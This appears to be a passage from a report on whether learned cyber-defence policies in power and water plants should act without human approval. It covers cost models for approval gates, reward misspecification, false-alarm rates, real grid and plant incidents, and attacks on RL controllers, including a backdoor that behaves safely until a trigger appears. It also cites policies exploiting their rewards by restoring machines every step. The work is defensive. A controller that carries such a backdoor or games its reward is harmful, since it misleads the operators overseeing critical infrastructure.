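Some recoveries are still urgent, such as regaining control of an open inlet valve before its tank overflows. Operating a plant by hand gives people more time to recover it, but not unlimited time. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, quotes the coalition's report on a SANS survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Most of the others therefore have a deadline for full recovery, which people can meet if they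 start promptly and the damage is limited.

These differences are a reason to separate containment from restart. Le and Stadler's "reset" combines them, so a policy that is not allowed to restart a machine is not allowed to contain the attack either. A separate isolation command would let a utility contain the attack immediately and take more time over the restart.

However, isolating a system can also do harm. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, responded to the coalition's report by pointing out that some old industrial systems cannot be cut off from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. In comments quoted by The IT Nerd, he described plants where taking one system offline could interrupt power, water or healthcare. In such a plant, an unwarranted isolation may do as much harm as an unwarranted restart, so the urgency of containing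 an attack does not settle whether to automate containment.

### When delay costs more than mistakes

The remaining premise compares two losses, and simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose a policy proposes an action after every alert. Let p be the probability that the alert is real. If it is false, the action does harm H. An approval gate catches a share q of these unwarranted actions, so on average it saves

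(1 − p) × q × H

per alert.

The gate has a price when the alert is real. The answer takes d minutes, during which the attack costs L per minute. The person also wrongly refuses a share r of the sound actions, and each refusal adds a further cost M because the attack continues. The average price per alert is p × (L × d + r × M). A gate therefore pays when

(1 − p) × q × H > p × (L × d + r × M).

The figures in this example are invented. One alert in five is real (p = 0.2). The person catches 70 per cent of unwarranted actions (q = 0.7), each of which would cost $500,000. The person takes 15 minutes to answer and refuses 5 per cent of sound actions (r = 0.05), and each refusal costs $1 million. On average, the gate saves 0.8 × 0.7 × $500,000 = $280,000 per alert.

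If the attack costs $10,000 a minute, the gate costs 0.2 × ($150,000 + $50,000) = $40,000 and is clearly worth having. At $100,000 a minute, it costs 0.2 × ($1,500,000 + $50,000) = $310,000, which is more than it saves. The gate breaks even at $90,000 a minute.

It helps to add the option of never acting on the alert. With the same figures, the average losses per alert are:

| Response to the alert | Attack costs $10,000 a minute | Attack costs $100,000 a minute |
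|---|---|---|
| Act at once, without consent | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Act only with consent | $160,000 | $430,000 |
| Never act | $230,000 | $500,000 |

For the slower loss, a policy that acts unattended is worse than no policy, because four in five alerts are false and acting on them does more harm than acting on the real ones prevents. For the faster loss, acting unattended is the best of the three options, but it beats the gate by only $30,000.

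The margin is so narrow that small changes reverse the result. At $100,000 a minute, the gate saves money overall if the answer comes in under 13.5 minutes instead of 15, or if the person catches more than 77.5 per cent of unwarranted actions. A utility in this position could gain more from a faster call-out than from removing the person. At $10,000 a minute, the catch rate hardly matters, because the gate saves money even if the person catches little more than one unwarranted action in ten.

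Better detection strengthens the case for autonomy. When delay costs $10,000 a minute, human approval costs more than it saves once about 64 per cent of alerts are real, because most of the actions it delays are then correct. At $100,000 a minute, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent. An engineer who wants to remove the approval step can therefore improve detection as well as the policy.

Staffing affects both r and d. Because an unanswered request counts as a refusal, r has to include the nights when nobody answers. A queue of requests increases d. At $10,000 a minute, the gate is worthwhile for delays of up to 135 minutes, and the engineer with 30 sites to review would exceed that limit at the fourteenth site.

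The formula assumes that loss builds up evenly, which is often false in a physical plant. An open valve may cause no loss for 40 minutes and a large one in the forty-first. A utility should then replace L × d with the probability that harm occurs during the wait, multiplied by the size of the harm. If an overflow would cost $5 million and has a 2 per cent chance of happening within the 15 minutes, the wait costs $100,000 on average when the alert is real, and the gate saves far more than it costs. If the chance is 50 per cent, the wait costs $2.5 million and the gate costs more than it saves. A utility can estimate this chance from the tank level and flow rate, which are more reliable guides than the average speed of attackers.

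The same test applies to Le and Stadler's penalties of 10 per 30-second step for a corrupted tank and 3 for resetting its process. With these penalties, the threshold rule orders a reset when the probability of corruption is above 0.3. A perfect approver would answer in one step, reject every needless reset and approve every sound one. At a probability of 0.3, this approver saves an expected 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 in needless resets but adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 through delay. Even perfect approval within 30 seconds is therefore a net loss, and the loss grows as the probability rises. If the penalty for a needless reset were 30 instead of 3, the saving at the same probability would be 21, which would justify a wait of up to seven steps, or three and a half minutes.

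## How a learned policy comes to take the wrong action

Whether removing the approval step is worthwhile depends on how often the policy is wrong, and in what way. Errors have four main causes: a reward that leaves out something important, a plant that differs from the simulator, ordinary activity that looks like an attack, and an adversary who manipulates the policy. A remedy for one may not help with the others. Some errors are unwarranted actions, which the policy takes when there is no attack or when the attack is different from the one it is responding to. Others are responses to a real attack that do more harm than good.

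### A reward that omits what matters

If the score used in training leaves out the water level, the policy does not learn to avoid an overflow. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) mention the extreme case of a network defence that locks every account. Such a policy can score well and still be worthless, because nobody can work.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute in London measured how much the choice of reward matters. They trained defenders in two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE, which model computer networks but not physical equipment. They set up Yawning Titan as a chain of 2 to 50 machines, where the attacker tries to take over as many as possible. MiniCAGE simulates a company network of 13 machines in three zones, where the attacker tries to reach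 a critical server. For each reward and set-up, they trained 25 policies and tested each in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

They judged all the policies by the same measure, whatever reward had shaped them: the highest number of machines the attacker held at any point in a step. Ordinary scores count only the machines held at the end of the step, so they miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step. The table gives the averages, and lower is better in the first three columns of figures:

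| Reward used in training | Machines held, chain | Machines held, company network | Disruptions of the critical server per episode | Restores per 100 steps, company network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus while the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 0.28 | 66 |
| Penalty for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 29 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Penalty for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
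| Detailed price list | 6.21 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 86 |

The "worst outcome" on the chain was the loss of every machine, and on the company network it was a disruption of the critical server. The reward that penalised only that disruption led to more disruptions than any other reward. Bates and colleagues point out that a penalty for failure gives the program less to learn from as its policy improves. A utility that simply attached a very large penalty to an overflow could have the same problem.

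Lists of penalties, such as Le and Stadler's cost table, are standard in this field. In the list supplied with Yawning Titan, the penalty for isolating one machine equals the penalty for leaving ten machines compromised for one step. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for such figures and recommend a simple reward for a clean network instead.

On the chain, Bates and colleagues' results strongly support this. On the company network, the simple bonus was only slightly better than the price list on average. In the worst 5 per cent of cases it was worse, with the attacker holding about 3.1 machines, compared with 2.0 under the price list. It also allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the critical server. The researchers still consider the policies trained with the simple bonus better aligned with the defender's goals, because they mostly confined the attacker to staff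 machines. If the critical server ran a pump, the pump's operator might well prefer the price list.

The simple rewards also include no penalty for restoring a machine. On the chain, when the attacker moved first in each step, policies trained with either of the two rewards that included the bonus restored a machine in all 100 steps. That makes sense in a simulator where restoring is instant and harmless. At Le and Stadler's pace of one decision every 30 seconds, it would mean restarting something in the plant every 30 seconds for 50 minutes. Adding a penalty for each restore does not reliably prevent this, since policies trained with such a penalty still restored a machine in 81 of the 100 steps.

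Engineers can look for this kind of error before a policy is used in a plant. Bates and colleagues found the constant restoring by counting their policies' actions. A water utility could likewise count litres spilled and hours of lost supply, whatever reward the policy was trained on. But such a check covers only what someone thought to measure. Bates and colleagues' own measure, for example, counts compromised machines and ignores downtime.

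### A plant that differs from the simulator

Even with a well-chosen reward, a policy learns only how to behave in the simulator. It picks up any regularity that helps it there, including some that exist only because the programmers kept the model simple. For example, in many cyber-defence simulators the attacker and defender each act once per step in a fixed order, but a real intruder doesn't wait for the defender to act.

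McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of turn order in MiniCAGE, where a perfect score is zero. A policy that had always moved first in training scored −17.2 when it moved first in the test, and −72.7 when the attacker did. They then varied the attacker. One type went straight for the critical server, and the other tried to take over the whole network on the way:

| Attacker in training | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the roaming attacker |
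|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Roaming | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

Training against both attackers made the policy less fragile, but its losses against the direct attacker were twice those of a policy trained only against that attacker. A utility doesn't know which attacker it will face, so it would have to accept these higher losses.

McFadden and colleagues also examined 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, published between 2018 and 2025, for 11 methodological faults. Two reviewers assessed each paper. Every paper had at least two of the faults, and the average was 5.8:

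| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that training had settled on a stable policy | 28 | 19 |
| Training settings not reported | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 |
| Incomplete description of the simulated task | 4 | 35 |
| No allowance for attackers or networks that change | 23 | 13 |
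| Gains not traced to the learned policy | 15 | 18 |
| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that real use could not meet | 10 | 9 |

These counts describe the research literature, and only some of them concern the gap between simulator and plant. A paper that omits its training settings may still contain a sound policy. Only seven of the 66 papers dealt with autonomous network defence, and four with the security of physical systems. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, though, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis all co-wrote the review, so the two studies are not independent criticisms of the field.

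The most important faults for recovery in OT concern hidden information and changing conditions. Forty papers did not fully account for what a defender cannot see, and eight of those acknowledged the problem without dealing with it. Le and Stadler did comparatively well by these standards. They modelled what the defender cannot see, published their learning curves and repeated each training run four times, one short of the minimum that McFadden and colleagues recommend. However, their attackers and plant stayed the same throughout.

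The usual way to address simulator mismatch is to add a more realistic stage between the simulator and the live system. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes such a method, in which researchers compute a response strategy in simulation, then evaluate and refine it on an emulated copy of the network. Le and Stadler used an emulated plant for evaluation and found a loss of performance that simulation alone would not have shown.

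An emulated copy can expose only the differences it reproduces. For example, it will not show how the policy copes with a valve that sticks in cold weather unless someone has built in both the valve and the weather. The copy also goes out of date when a utility replaces a pump or updates a controller's software. Earlier test results then no longer reflect the current plant, so someone has to decide which changes require retesting the policy.

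### Rare attacks and false alarms

Le and Stadler's policy makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. If it acted wrongly in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods, it would take about three unwarranted actions a day, or more than 1,000 a year, even though that error rate would be excellent in many other uses of machine learning.

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even if the detector is good. Let p be the share of periods in which an attack is under way, d the chance of an alarm in such a period, and f the chance of an alarm in a quiet one. The probability that an alarm is real is then

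P(attack | alarm) = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

Suppose a plant suffers one attack a year, lasting 50 minutes. That is 100 periods out of about 1,051,000. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm in 99 of those 100 periods. The false-alarm rate determines the rest:

| False alarms per quiet period | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | 1% |
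| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,050 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 105 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 99% |

Catching all 100 attack periods instead of 99 would hardly change the last column. The figures in that column also look better than they should, because all 99 real alarms come from the same attack. Even with one false alarm per 100,000 quiet periods, a policy that acted on every alarm would take about 11 unwarranted actions for each attack.

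Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this reasoning to argue that the false-alarm rate, not the share of attacks caught, limits what an intrusion detector can do. A later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required false-alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases.

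Detectors have improved since then, but they still raise many false alarms. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a neural network that wrongly flags about 2 per cent of harmless network connections on a standard test dataset, compared with 5.5 per cent for an older method. On a network with 50,000 harmless connections an hour, a 2 per cent rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts an hour.

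*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01 per cent were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, and another 27 per cent were attempts that failed. In 49 per cent, the detector correctly recognised suspicious activity, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A better detector would not remove alerts of this last kind. If an engineer loads a new program onto a controller, an alert that someone has changed the program is accurate, but resetting the controller would be a mistake. To avoid it, the policy would need to know about the maintenance schedule.

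Every episode in Le and Stadler's training and tests contained an attacker, so the tests could not measure the policy's false-alarm rate in a plant that is not under attack. The filter that estimates the state of the system also assumes that an attacker is present from the start. In a plant that goes years without an intrusion, the policy may therefore be too quick to treat ambiguous traffic as an attack.

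False alarms tend to come in runs, because a maintenance job that looks like an intrusion usually lasts longer than one 30-second period. Waiting for a second alarm therefore helps much less than it would if false alarms were independent. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 quiet periods, two in a row would occur about once in a million periods, or once a year, if they were independent. If one false alarm makes another in the next period 50 per cent likely, the rate is one in 2,000, which is more than one a day.

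Le and Stadler's filter also accumulates evidence over time, and it treats each period's traffic as separate evidence. In a real plant, it could therefore count a long maintenance job as strong and growing evidence of an attack. Their emulated plant would not reveal this weakness, because its occasional background tasks occur independently of one another.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action it triggers. Saving an extra copy of the logs three times a day is harmless, but resetting a controller that often is not. A utility can measure the false-alarm rate cheaply by giving the policy live measurements and recording what it would have done, without letting it act. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the utility would need about 300,000 independent quiet periods without a false alarm, which would take 104 days at one plant. Showing that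 the rate is below one in a million would take almost three years.

### An adversary who manipulates the policy

An intruder can try to cause such errors deliberately. Fake readings that look normal may keep the policy from responding to a real attack. Traffic that looks like an intrusion may cause it to reset a healthy controller, so that the defence itself does the damage. Average error rates are a poor measure of this risk, because an adversary looks for the situations in which the policy is weakest.

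A controller trained for safety can still be made to take the wrong action. "Safe" reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that misled such controllers in robot and driving tasks by slightly altering their observations. The defences tested gave only partial protection. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that tampering with the training can produce a controller that behaves safely until a chosen signal appears. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably not contain that signal, so a utility that buys a trained policy also has to trust whoever trained it. Neither study involved a power grid or a water plant.

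A controller can sometimes detect that its readings are false. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an adversary who watches a plant to learn how it behaves, then replaces its readings with invented ones. The controller has learned a value for each action in each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on. When a reward arrives, the detector compares that value with the reward plus the value of the next situation. If the readings come from an imperfect imitation of the plant, the average difference drifts outside the range that the controller's own errors could produce.

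The detector is sure to work in the long run, without false alarms, only if

Φ > 2 · (1 + γ) · ε.

Φ is the smallest drift that the adversary's errors cause in any situation, and ε is an upper bound on the error in the controller's own values. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later. If γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, Φ has to exceed 0.28. If the adversary falsifies the readings only a quarter of the time, this threshold rises fourfold to 1.12. In effect, the controller's knowledge of the plant must be considerably more accurate than the adversary's.

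Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the controller's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the adversary's, whatever detector it uses. This partly favours the defender, because a utility may have years of records from its own plant, while a recent intruder has seen little. The advantage is smaller if the intruder has been watching quietly for months.

The guarantee holds only as the number of observations grows without limit, and a tank may overflow long before the average settles. The test was also simple, with 11 positions on a line and γ = 0.4. Their detector's learning time grows in proportion to (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4 but about 4 million for γ = 0.99, the value Le and Stadler used in training. A controller that plans far ahead may therefore need much more experience before this method can protect it.

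Recovery may fail even when an attack is correctly detected. *RISK* describes a small manufacturing plant in which two robots take turns at a shared kiln, with little time between turns. The prescribed recovery slows the robots gradually, which works only if enough time remains between their turns. An intruder can use up this margin unnoticed, after which the procedure can no longer prevent a collision, even though detection and response both work as designed. A learned policy that chose the same gradual slowdown would also fail.

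### Safety responses that help the attacker

A prescribed response can also give an attacker a new route. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues at Colorado State University showed this in *Safety Graph* (October 2026), using a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and four other main units. They asked whether an intruder already in the office network could cause the reactor to rupture.

The model combined three kinds of diagram that engineers usually keep separate. An attack graph shows which intrusions become possible after others have succeeded. A fault tree shows how smaller failures combine into larger ones. An event tree lists the safety steps that follow a fault, such as an alarm, an operator check or an automatic shutdown, and shows what happens if each is carried out or skipped. The model included 32 faults, each with five or six safety steps. A planning program then searched for any sequence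 of events that led from the intruder's foothold to the rupture.

The program found no such sequence when it considered only attacks and faults, but it found one when the safety steps were included. The sequence was possible because the safety procedure requires staff to inspect the controller's program from the engineering workstation after a sensor failure. This workstation is normally disconnected, and connecting it for the check let the intruder reach it.

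Podder and colleagues replayed the sequence on their test bench to confirm that each step was possible. The path disappeared if the operator skipped the check, or if the workstation stayed isolated from the rest of the network during the check. Isolation is the better remedy, because the operator needs the check to find out whether someone has tampered with the controller.

The result shows that a path exists, but not how likely an attacker is to find and use it. It also depends on this plant's layout, because the check would have added no exposure if the workstation had been connected all along. The model covers only known software weaknesses and assumes that each safety step has a fixed result.

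In the study, people opened the path by correctly following a safety procedure written for them. No learned policy was involved, but the result is still evidence against predictable responses in general, whether a person or a program carries them out. Requiring human approval would not help if the approver consulted the same procedure and agreed that the check was due.

Le and Stadler's policy could create a similar exposure. If an intruder still controls an operator's screen or the engineering workstation when a PLC is reset, the intruder receives the PLC's new address too. The intruder therefore needs to be removed from those machines before the reset.

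Making responses unpredictable would be a poor solution, because staff need to know what their equipment will do. Predictability also helps the defender. Podder and colleagues could find the dangerous check because the procedures were written down, and the program searched the whole model in 0.8 seconds. Engineers would first have to test how a learned policy responds to each fault, and the search would miss any response the tests had not triggered.

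## Incidents in which automatic control caused or spread harm

Accidents in working plants reveal settings and interactions that simulators leave out. The six cases here come from power grids, a nuclear plant, a petrochemical refinery and a cloud provider, with one comparison from aviation. They show how a response that suits one machine can harm the system around it. All the automation involved followed fixed, human-written rules, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often a learned policy would go wrong.

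### Relays that mistook heavy load for a short circuit

A protective relay on a long transmission line can look for short circuits by dividing the voltage by the current:

Z = V / I.

A short circuit makes the current surge and the voltage drop, so the relay disconnects the line when the impedance Z (voltage divided by current) falls below a set value. Heavy load on a weakened grid also lowers Z. If the voltage falls by 10 per cent and the current doubles, Z falls by 55 per cent even though the line has no fault.

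On 14 August 2003, lines in north-eastern Ohio began to fail at 15:05, and the remaining lines carried more current. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although the line had no short circuit. The failure then spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. In its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC concluded that the protection and controls of the time would have had little or no chance of stopping the cascade after that trip. Layton, who wrote a training course on the blackout, adds that the relays' speed helped spread the cascade. Engineers had not set relays or load shedding with a cascade in mind.

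Operators had about an hour to act before the Sammis–Star line tripped, but they did not know how bad the situation was, partly because their tools did not show them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* describes computer failures at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, followed by the loss of three large lines and "many phone calls". With working alarms, operators might have cut off some customers to relieve the remaining lines.

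The relay needed to be set so that heavy load could not trip it. Requiring human approval before it trips would be dangerous, because a line with a real short circuit has to disconnect within a fraction of a second.

### A hidden counter in South Australia

On 28 September 2016, a storm with two tornadoes tore down transmission lines in South Australia. Each short circuit made the voltage dip. Wind turbines can normally keep running through such dips. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) is the official account by the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid.

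InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes the Australian Energy Market Operator's main finding. Protection settings at eight wind farms let the turbines keep running through only a pre-set number of voltage dips within two minutes. When the dips exceeded that number, the turbines cut their output, and the grid lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds.

More power then flowed in from neighbouring Victoria over the Heywood interconnector. About 700 milliseconds after the last wind farm cut back, the flow triggered a protection scheme that disconnected the interconnector, according to an ABC News report reposted in Lethal Heating's *AEMO releases final report into SA* (2017). A minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2016) that this prevented damage to the interconnector but removed 900 megawatts, which the remaining generators could not replace. The frequency fell too fast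 for automatic load shedding to save the state's grid.

The counter was a kind of action limit, since it capped how often a turbine would ride through a voltage dip. AEMO did not know about the counter because none of the simulation models it had received included it. A recovery policy trained on those models would have learned that the wind farms stay connected however often the voltage dips.

The remedy was a more tolerant setting that the grid operator knew about. NERC's *Loss of Wind Turbines due to Transient Voltage Disturbances* (2017) reports that on 3 March 2017, after the owners had changed the settings, an equipment failure caused three voltage disturbances within 1.6 seconds, and every wind plant in the state rode through them. NERC counts this as a success, but it was a mild test. AGL, which operated some of the wind farms, says its active turbines had already ridden through at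 least three faults during the 2016 storm.

### Overvoltage in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and about 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. These are the main events from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and from Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*:

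| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes, and operators take steps to damp them |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
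| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant's protection measured a high voltage and disconnected the plant, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less current. Both changes raised the voltage further, which led more plants to disconnect.

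Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid. Bialek notes that transmission voltages stayed below that limit until 12:33:18, after the three groups of plants in the table had disconnected. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some plants disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed the grid itself to reach 435 kilovolts at times.

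Load shedding then cut off customers in response to the falling frequency. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

Operators had 22 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. They could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 42 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was still unconnected at 12:32, but staff had to switch the reactors by hand and had disconnected some of them during the earlier oscillations. Their other steps against the oscillations, such as reconnecting lines and reducing exports, also raised the voltage. Here the panel recommends more automation, with reactors that switch on without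 an operator, as about half of those in France already can.

Portugal's larger wind and solar plants helped to control voltage, and none of the country's generators disconnected before 12:33:18. The contrast with Spain supports the panel's emphasis on how plants respond to voltage, although the two countries differ in other ways.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), put more of the blame on the generating companies. It said that plants had disconnected incorrectly, that conventional generators had absorbed too little reactive power, and that its own defence systems had worked as planned. The panel confirmed some of these shortcomings but also found that the rules neither specified how generators should respond to fast changes nor imposed a financial penalty for falling short. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the generating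 companies.

Several changes would have reduced the risk: trip settings that matched the rules, short delays, automatic reactors, and wind and solar plants that responded to voltage. Requiring human approval for each disconnection would have left plant operators to make the same decisions in seconds, without knowing what other plants were doing.

After the collapse, restoring power took up to 16 hours in Spain and up to 12 in Portugal. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, so staff had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones. The panel listed uncontrolled renewable generation among the problems that made small restored areas unstable. An automated recovery system would have faced the same problem, because reconnecting a line can also reconnect solar panels that nobody controls.

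### Missing data and a faulty sensor

On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a business-network computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The update led to a 48-hour emergency shutdown, Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post*. The computer monitored data from a control system, and the update synchronised data between the two. According to a reposted copy of the story, *Cyber incident blamed for nuclear power plant shutdown*, the control system's data was reset when the computer restarted. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down.

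The plant's owner said that the emergency systems had performed as designed. A reactor whose water level is unknown should probably not keep running, so the shutdown was defensible. The weakness was that a business computer could overwrite data that a safety system relied on. A one-way link, which lets data leave the control system but not enter it, would have prevented this. A reviewer could also have stopped the update, but only if they knew what a restart would do to the control system.

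A recovery action can cause the same problem. If a controller reads a blank value from an engineering workstation that is restarting after a reset and treats it as zero, the controller may start a pump or shut down a process that the attacker never touched.

The Hatch safety system acted once and left the reactor in a safe state, but the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this measurement. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. The pilots raised the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

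Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. A learned policy that receives new measurements every 30 seconds needs a similar limit on repeated actions. Without one, a sensor stuck at a false value could cause the policy to reset the same controller 120 times an hour.

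### A justified shutdown and a premature restart

In August 2017 attackers used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. They tried to reprogram its controllers, which could have left the plant without protection. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that a check on the program code failed and the safety system shut the process down.

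The signal therefore came from a software fault rather than a dangerous pressure or temperature. SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* dates the shutdown to 7:43 p.m. on 4 August and reports that engineers in the control room noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The company lost production, but shutting down was a sound response because nobody could trust the controller's program. The shutdown also led to the discovery of the attackers, who had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

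The people handling the aftermath had much more time than the controllers, but they misread the cause. The company's main support provider for its safety systems did not at first recognise a cyberattack, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. Julian Gutmanis, a consultant on the response, recalls in WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World’s “Most Murderous” Malware* (2019) that the plant was running again after a second incident while he was dealing with the malware.

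Requiring human approval before restart would not have been enough, because people were already making that decision. They also needed evidence, such as a comparison of each safety controller's program with a trusted copy. Jeffries and colleagues recommend keeping the controllers out of programming mode during normal operation and raising an alarm if one enters it.

A learned policy could make the same mistake more quickly. If its reward penalises downtime and its measurements do not include the state of the safety controllers, training will favour an early restart.

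### Recovery software that blocked recovery

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, is relevant even though it involved no industrial equipment, because the software that failed was meant to keep a service available and repair faults. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of that software interfered with each other.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Customers' programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that translates names into network addresses. One program writes plans for the directory's entries, and three independent copies of another program carry them out. Before it starts applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

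On the night of 19 October, one copy made this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address for the database in that region. The deletion also prevented any copy from applying another plan.

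The failure took effect immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and had restored all the directory's information by 2:25 a.m. Checking again immediately before each change would have prevented the overwrite, and a rule against deleting the active plan would have prevented the empty entry.

An approval gate can also fail because the check behind it is out of date. Suppose an operator approves a controller reset, but the command waits in a queue for 15 minutes while a technician repairs the controller by hand. The reset would then interrupt a healthy controller, even though the operator had approved it. Approval therefore needs an expiry time, and the software should check the controller again just before it acts.

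The outage continued after the database recovered. The program that manages AWS's physical servers tried to reconnect to a very large number of them, which took so long that attempts timed out and the program put them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers got the recovery moving again by limiting new work and restarting selected machines.

Later that morning, automatic health checks began to remove working equipment. New servers had entered service before their network settings reached them, so they failed the checks even when healthy. The software repeatedly removed equipment and put it back, which overloaded the checking system and triggered larger removals. Monitoring alerted engineers at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 they solved the problem by turning off the automatic removals.

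AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers, can remove in this way. In a hypothetical group of 20 servers that each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, ten will almost never fail together. If ten checks do fail at once, a shared cause is far more likely, and it may be a fault in the system running the checks.

An attack can also hit many systems at once, as the July 2026 campaign against water systems did. A strict cap on simultaneous actions could then slow a justified response. A utility could let the software act on its own up to the cap and require a person's approval for any further actions.

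### How long people had

The time available differed greatly between disconnecting equipment and returning it to service:

| Incident | Time for a person to act | Could an approval gate have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | About an hour before the Sammis–Star trip | Not at the relay |
| South Australia, 2016 | Under 7 seconds at the wind farms, then 0.7 seconds at the interconnector | No |
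| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 22 seconds after the first large disconnection | No |
| Hatch, 2008 | As long as needed before the update | Yes, with knowledge of the data link |
| Triton, 2017 | As long as the plant stayed shut | Yes, with a check of the safety controllers |
| AWS, deleted addresses | None once the deletion began | Only if it covered deletions of active plans |
| AWS, health checks | 2 hours 44 minutes from alert to switch-off | Yes, for large removals |

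In all three blackouts, the automatic disconnections happened too fast for a person to approve them. There was plenty of time to approve software updates and restarts, as there was during the recovery in Ukraine in 2015, when staff restored power by hand after a cyberattack. This is another reason to set different approval rules for disconnection and restart.

However, time alone did not produce good decisions. Ohio's operators had an hour but lacked a clear picture of the grid, and the refinery's staff misdiagnosed the problem while the plant was stopped. In both cases, better information would have helped more than another human approval.

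### What accident reports can establish

Inquiries follow failures, so they say little about how often automation works. A failure rate is

harmful actions / all actions,

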